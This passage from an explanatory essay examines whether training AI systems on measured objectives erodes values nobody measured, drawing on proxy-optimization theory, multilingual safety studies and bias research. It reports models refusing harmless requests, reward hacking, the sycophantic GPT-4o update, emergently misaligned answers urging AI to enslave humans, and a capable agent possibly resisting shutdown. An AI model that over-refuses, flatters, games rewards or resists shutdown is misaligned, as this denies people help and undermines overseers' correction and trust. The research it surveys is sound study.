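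A developer could rule out this particular trick, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many others to list in advance. They proved a lower limit on how much information a safe objective must contain. It grows with

information needed to identify one safe outcome × number of fallback outcomes needed.

The agent needs a list of safe outcomes to fall back on because any particular one will probably be impossible. For a software agent, fully describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

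The proof assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about others, which isn't how people learn values. Someone who understands why a chatbot should respect a Ramadan fast can make a good guess about how it should treat a Yom Kippur fast. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by letting the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. Their conclusion then holds only if the outcomes in a group tend to be possible or impossible together. If each group usually contained at least one outcome the agent could reach, the agent would need far fewer fallbacks.

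Weak optimization can still reduce an omitted value. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an agent that responds partly to its evaluation and partly to what its designer really wants. They proved that if the agent has limited effort to divide, it generally gives unmeasured qualities less than they deserve. Suppose there are two equally important qualities, the evaluation covers only one, and quality grows with the square root of effort. The unmeasured quality then gets this share of the effort:

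(1 − λ)² ÷ (1 + (1 − λ)²),

where λ is how far the evaluation drives the agent's behavior, from 0 to 1. With λ at 0 the share is 50%, as it should be. It drops to 20% when λ is 0.5 and to about 1% when λ is 0.9.

This prediction is more believable than total loss, but it also depends on values competing for effort. In Wang and Huang's model, each unit of effort improves only one quality, so their description of reward hacking as inevitable is too strong for cases where one action serves several values.

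They also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because people care about how the tools work together. Ten tools have 45 possible pairs, and 100 tools have 4,950. Suppose all the pairs matter, each tool and each pair has one quality to check, and evaluators can make only two checks per tool. They then cover 20 of 55 qualities with ten tools and 200 of 5,050 with 100 tools, so coverage falls from 36% to 4%. But these qualities are things like whether one program's output suits another, so the calculation doesn't show that human values are omitted from the evaluation at the same rate.

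### Limiting optimization on purpose

If the damage comes from optimizing too hard, developers could stop early. Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' Law". They proved that, under a mild condition, even a little information about what people want is enough to build a proxy that improves on the starting point, provided the agent's optimization is limited by the right amount. In practice, developers limit optimization by stopping training early or by penalizing a model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself.

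The website example shows why the right amount is hard to find. The best place to stop is (5, 5, 5, 5), but the proxy keeps rising past that point just as before. The company would have to know how diversity and well-being are changing to see that total utility has peaked.

Cross and colleagues also suggest using a quantilizer, which picks at random from the highest-scoring few percent of options instead of always taking the top one. Suppose that, of 1,000 plans, the one the proxy scores highest would be a disaster. An agent that maximizes the score always chooses that plan, while a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% chooses it one time in 100. This works well against rare mistakes like the one in the railway example. It helps less in the website example, where nearly all the high-scoring options have little diversity or well-being.

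An agent that holds back also does less good. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that an employer give the work that is easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another. A hospital could similarly let an AI system optimize its appointment schedule and leave chaplain visits entirely to people. This works only if the schedule leaves the chaplains the time and rooms they need.

### Changing the objective over time

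Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that people can do better by regularly choosing a new proxy than by keeping the same one. Each proxy should include the attributes that add the most utility for the resources they use. At (1, 1, 7, 7), revenue and engagement quality add seven times as much as diversity and well-being, so the original proxy is a good choice at first. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four add the same amount, and the company should stop optimizing. The method works only if people correct the proxy often and the agent doesn't destroy one value without gaining anything in return.

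Alternatively, developers could forbid the agent to change anything outside the proxy. This prevents harm to omitted values but can also block progress. The website that begins at (1, 1, 7, 7) already uses all its resources, so an agent that must keep diversity and well-being at 7 can't improve anything. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that combining the two methods leads to the best possible state if returns diminish. In the combined method, the company lets the agent make trade-offs only between the attributes that are most and least valuable at the margin, holds the others fixed, and keeps choosing new pairs.

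Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. He considers a less demanding rule, under which people optimize until things seem to be getting worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. They would only need a general sense of whether life is improving. But harm may appear late or be caused by something other than the optimization, and a capable agent might resist being switched off.

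The harder problem for neglected values is that a system can seem better overall when it has not improved for a minority. If a chatbot update pleases most users slightly but mishandles the religious practice of a few, average satisfaction can still rise. The company will then change the objective only if those few complain or someone examines their ratings separately.

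## Whether trained models neglect the values nobody measured

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an agent that fully optimizes an incomplete objective reduces every omitted attribute to its lowest possible value. Chatbots differ from that agent because they first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict human writing, including sermons, parish newsletters and arguments about factory farms.

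If the formal argument describes real training, values that nobody measures should get worse as developers optimize the ones they do measure. But a model may pick up those values in pretraining, or training on a related value may extend to them. In that case they should hold steady or improve. A simple ratio helps to compare the evidence:

carry-over = share of failures removed where nobody trained ÷ share of failures removed where developers did train.

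Suppose training cuts a chatbot's insults toward women from 20% of answers to 2%, and its insults toward Dalits from 20% to 11%. That removes 90% of the first problem and 45% of the second, so carry-over is 0.5. A negative figure would mean insults toward Dalits had become more common, as the formal argument predicts. A figure between 0 and 1 means Dalits benefit, but less than women, the group the developers had in mind.

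### The update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

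OpenAI trains such models partly by having them write answers, scoring the answers with several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. No launch test measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, discourages it.

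This looks a lot like what the formal argument describes, since the measured scores rose while an untested value got worse. But researchers had not neglected sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, though they had no launch test for it. Sycophancy had also been under some control before the update without a launch test, so training can protect a value that the final tests leave out. The explanation of what caused the problem is OpenAI's own early assessment, and no published experiment separates the effects of the different changes.

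The problem was also unusually easy to notice. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and within two days it was clear that something was wrong. If the update had only made the chatbot worse at advising people fasting for Ramadan, far fewer users would have had reason to complain.

### When emotional reliance became a test

Some people become so attached to a chatbot that their relationships, well-being or obligations suffer. OpenAI calls this emotional reliance. It relates to community, one of the values that barely appear in earlier counts of research.

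OpenAI was slow to test for emotional reliance before launches. In May 2025 it was researching the problem, but its launch checks did not yet cover it. After GPT-5 came out in August, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* still listed emotional reliance among the problems the company was working on. On October 27, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models, along with mental health emergencies such as psychosis.

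OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores on the new tests for the August model and an October update. A score is the share of answers that did not break OpenAI's policy. The last row averages the 11 categories that OpenAI was already testing.

| Test | August 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new) | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Mental health emergencies (new) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
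| Average of 11 older categories | 0.810 | 0.864 |

Models scored much lower in August on the previously untested values, but this is weak evidence of neglect because OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. A model that fails in only 5% of difficult conversations will score about 50% if half the test consists of its known failures. OpenAI built the older tests in the same way, but had more time to train against them.

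After OpenAI defined the problem of emotional reliance and trained a model on it, the failure rate on its automated test fell by 95%. The estimated fall in ordinary use was about 80%. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, though they disagreed with one another about a quarter of the time. These figures use different conversations and baselines, so they can't be compared directly, but it would not be surprising if a model improved most on its developer's own test.

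This evidence shows that emotional reliance was a large enough problem to matter, but not whether training had been making it worse, because the automated scores start in August 2025. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment, which would be 750,000 people out of 500 million. A test that scores single answers may miss harm that develops slowly. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described updates meant to catch risks that emerge over time.

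### Safety training in English and other languages

Language allows a cleaner test of carry-over, because researchers can train a model to refuse harmful requests in English and then test it on the same kinds of request in Slovenian. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) started with two Llama 3.1 models with their refusals deliberately disabled. They trained some copies on pairs of good and bad answers in English alone, and others on pairs in 12 European languages. The table shows how often the larger model gave harmful answers.

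| Language of the request | Before training | English-only training | Training in all 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Six languages with the most text (average, including English) | 67.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Six languages with less text (average) | 68.7% | 9.1% | 0.8% |
| Slovenian (one of those six) | 73.3% | 19.8% | 1.5% |

Carry-over from English was about 0.87 for the six languages with less text and 0.73 for Slovenian. These figures are far from the collapse the formal argument predicts, though a Slovenian speaker would still get a harmful answer one time in five. In the smaller model, carry-over to the same six languages was 0.96, and English-only training did slightly better than training in all 12. When Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the larger model on every language except English, harmful answers in English also fell, to 2.4%.

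The experiment may overstate how well English-only training works, because the original Llama models had already learned to refuse in several languages, and the new training may have restored some of that behavior. On the other hand, the 12-language training used 12 times as many examples, so part of its advantage may come from the amount of data. All 12 languages are European, and even Latvian has far more text online than most of the world's languages.

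Results across more languages depend heavily on the model. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, took 200 harmful requests in English and produced versions of them in 60 languages. These are the shares that got a harmful answer:

| Model | Original English | Translated |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% |
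| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% |

Testing Olmo only in English would have revealed nothing wrong with it. Qwen's results show that a language gap isn't inevitable, and Llama did worst in English. Low rates of harm can come with unnecessary refusals, though. GPT-OSS also refused 31.8% of the harmless requests that Neuwinger and colleagues wrote to match the harmful ones. That figure is probably too high, since human raters agreed only 65% of the time that a "harmless" request was harmless.

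Neuwinger and colleagues also replaced generic details with local ones, such as the name of an extremist group in the country concerned. Seven of the eight models they tested gave harmful answers less often to these versions than to plain translations, with differences ranging from slight to large. The local set was smaller and more selective, so the averages aren't strictly comparable. Some failures, however, appeared only with the local details.

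The amount of text in a language seems to explain much of the variation. Several studies reviewed in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) identify pretraining coverage as the main bottleneck. Korean, which has plenty of text, fits this explanation. In *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), closed commercial models refused 65.9% of adversarial requests in Korean and 61.2% in English.

### What gender training does to other biases

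Most of the bias papers in Ghosh and Wilson's sample study gender, so it matters whether reducing gender bias also helps other groups. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three small models on 3,847 gender questions from the BBQ benchmark and then tested them on its other categories. Overall accuracy rose for every category in all three models.

The picture is less encouraging for questions that don't contain enough information, where the right answer is "unknown". The table shows the change in accuracy on those questions, in percentage points:

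| Category | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (questions not used in training) | +10.8 | +19.8 | +0.6 |
| Race or ethnicity | +6.6 | +11.6 | +1.5 |
| Religion | +0.9 | +2.4 | +2.8 |
| Disability | +2.2 | −4.0 | +4.2 |
| Sexual orientation | −0.2 | −5.6 | −2.1 |
| Physical appearance | −11.0 | −14.3 | −2.4 |

In Llama, the training removed 65% of the errors on gender and 37% of those on race, a carry-over of 0.56. The carry-over to physical appearance was negative in all three models, and Mistral's errors on it roughly doubled. This is the clearest case here of training on one value making another worse.

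The models may, however, have become more willing to name a person rather than more prejudiced. That would improve accuracy when the text identifies someone but reduce it otherwise. On questions that contain enough information, accuracy on physical appearance rose by 9 to 25 points. Paraschou and colleagues measured accuracy, which doesn't show whether the wrong answers followed a stereotype. They also trained and tested the models on similar multiple-choice questions, with two options in training and three in testing, and acknowledge that they can't fully separate learning about fairness from learning the format. Their tables contain some errors, including an impossible p-value of 1.611, but the figures for physical appearance are consistent with the published totals.

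In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four quick fixes, such as editing a few of a model's internal weights or adding an instruction to the prompt, to ten models. Each of the 160 experiments targeted one type of bias: gender, race, religion or profession. Only 20.6% of the experiments significantly improved the score for the targeted bias, while scores got significantly worse in 31.5% of the checks on other biases.

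The score combines bias with coherence:

score = coherence × min(s, 100 − s) ÷ 50,

where s is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a stereotype to its opposite. If s stays at 60 while coherence falls from 90 to 80, the score drops from 72 to 64, although the model is no more biased than before. Many of the declines may therefore reflect damage to the model's general grasp of language. Religion was the category most affected by fixes aimed elsewhere, but it had only 78 test items, so a change in one answer can move the score by more than two points. And since most of the fixes failed even at their own target, the experiment says little about the side effects of a fix that works.

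The caste results from Vedula and colleagues fall between those of these two studies. Their safety instructions and worked examples removed about 90% of the measured gender bias and about 60% of the caste bias. Paraschou's and Chand's teams each report religion as a single category, so neither study can show whether models treat Jains or Parsis worse than Christians.

### Narrow training with broad effects

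Training a model on one narrow subject can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user. The examples had nothing to do with politics or ethics, but on a selected set of open-ended questions, the trained model gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

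In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The broad misbehavior disappeared. The original model had apparently learned something about what kind of assistant would deceive a user, and then applied it to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from researchers at OpenAI, found that training on a few hundred examples of good behavior was enough to restore a model that had gone wrong in this way.

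These experiments are evidence against the assumption that values compete separately for resources. If a model's behavior toward a programmer is linked to its behavior toward everyone else, training it to be honest about code might make it more considerate of a fasting Muslim, even if nobody thought to include that case in training. The same link could also let a poorly chosen reward in one area damage many values at once. The published cases of harm are much more dramatic than the evidence of benefit, which comes mostly from repairing models that researchers had just damaged.

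Developers have begun to rely on this kind of generalization. In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating judgment and good values to imposing strict rules, in part because a model can learn the wrong lesson from a narrow rule. For example, a model that must always recommend professional help when someone is upset might learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping. Claude is also supposed to weigh considerations such as human communities and traditions, and the interests of nonhuman beings that matter morally.

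A written aim gives people something to hold a developer to, and it brings values like tradition into training even if no benchmark measures them. But it is not evidence that the model has those values. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the April 2025 update made ChatGPT more sycophantic.

### New tests for agency, flourishing and animals

Several teams have written tests for values that earlier benchmarks left out. Their first results are from 2025, so they describe models that have since been replaced.

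*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether chatbots support people's control over their own lives, for example by asking what a user means, encouraging learning and leaving important decisions to the user. Support was low to moderate overall. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding manipulation of users' values, so a model can score well overall and still be weak in one area.

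*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard et al., 2025) tested 28 models on seven aspects of a good life, including faith and spirituality. The highest overall score was 72 out of 100. Faith was among the weakest areas, along with character and meaning. The overall score is a geometric mean, which a low score in one area pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. For example, six scores of 80 and one of 20 have a geometric mean of 66 and an ordinary average of 71.

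This is some of the most direct evidence on piety, and it supports the view that models handle it worse than other values. But people disagree about when a chatbot should mention religion. If someone asks how to cope with losing a job, one rater may want the answer to mention prayer, while another may think the chatbot should wait for the user to bring up religion. A model may score low on faith because it is deliberately neutral, which many users would prefer.

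*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) found that models could reliably recognize statements that discriminate against animals because of their species, but rarely condemned them. When asked to write text, the models often rationalized harm to farmed animals but refused to do so for other animals. Many people also accept harm to pigs that they would not accept to dogs, so the models seem to have learned this value from human writing, including its inconsistencies. Preference data may do little to correct it, since only about 3% of the items Obi and colleagues labeled fell under justice and the rights of people and animals.

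Pretraining can therefore preserve a value and still leave it neglected. A model trained on what people write will tend to reflect how much those people care about pigs or Dalits, which may be much less than they should.

### Recognizing a value that has carried over

A model can score well on a new test without having the value the test is meant to measure. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) studied how models respond to harmful requests in ten African languages, including Wolof and Oromo. The models' answers were often too poor to help anyone. A crude test would count such answers as safe, but the same model would give harmful ones once its Wolof improved.

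Azime and colleagues deal with this by writing two harmful and two harmless requests for each situation. A model that understands the danger should refuse the harmful pair and help with the harmless one. The same approach would work for other values. To test respect for a religious fast, researchers could ask a chatbot for headache advice, once as a user who is fasting and once as a user who isn't. A chatbot that never mentions food would look respectful with the fasting user, but would fail the other if she simply hadn't eaten all day.

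Small tests can also miss fairly common failures. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that one small model gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English but 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests in five other languages. When a test of n independent items finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, which is 4% for 75 items.

Another option is to look inside the model. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, recorded the numbers that models compute internally as they process a request. The difference between the averages for harmful and harmless English requests gives a direction associated with refusing. They calculated the same difference in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi and measured how much of the English signal it contained:

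retained signal = (English direction · other direction) ÷ (English direction · English direction).

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A value of 1 would mean that the other language produced the full English signal. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, literal translations retained less than 10% of that signal, and six of these values were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

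This suggests that the internal basis for refusing carries over poorly to these languages. But Oppong and colleagues analyzed internal signals instead of the models' answers, and a model might refuse in Hausa through a different mechanism. The method also requires someone to know which value to look for and to write examples of it, so it can't reveal a value that everyone has overlooked.

Running new tests on old models would help to separate decline from carry-over. OpenAI did this on a small scale when it gave the August version of GPT-5 a test of emotional reliance that had not existed when that version launched, so nobody could have trained the model to pass it. Researchers could also write a test of respect for religious practice and run it on five successive releases from one developer. Falling scores would suggest that training had been weakening that respect, while rising scores would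 mean it had improved without anyone measuring it. Outsiders could already do this with open-weight models if they have kept the old versions.
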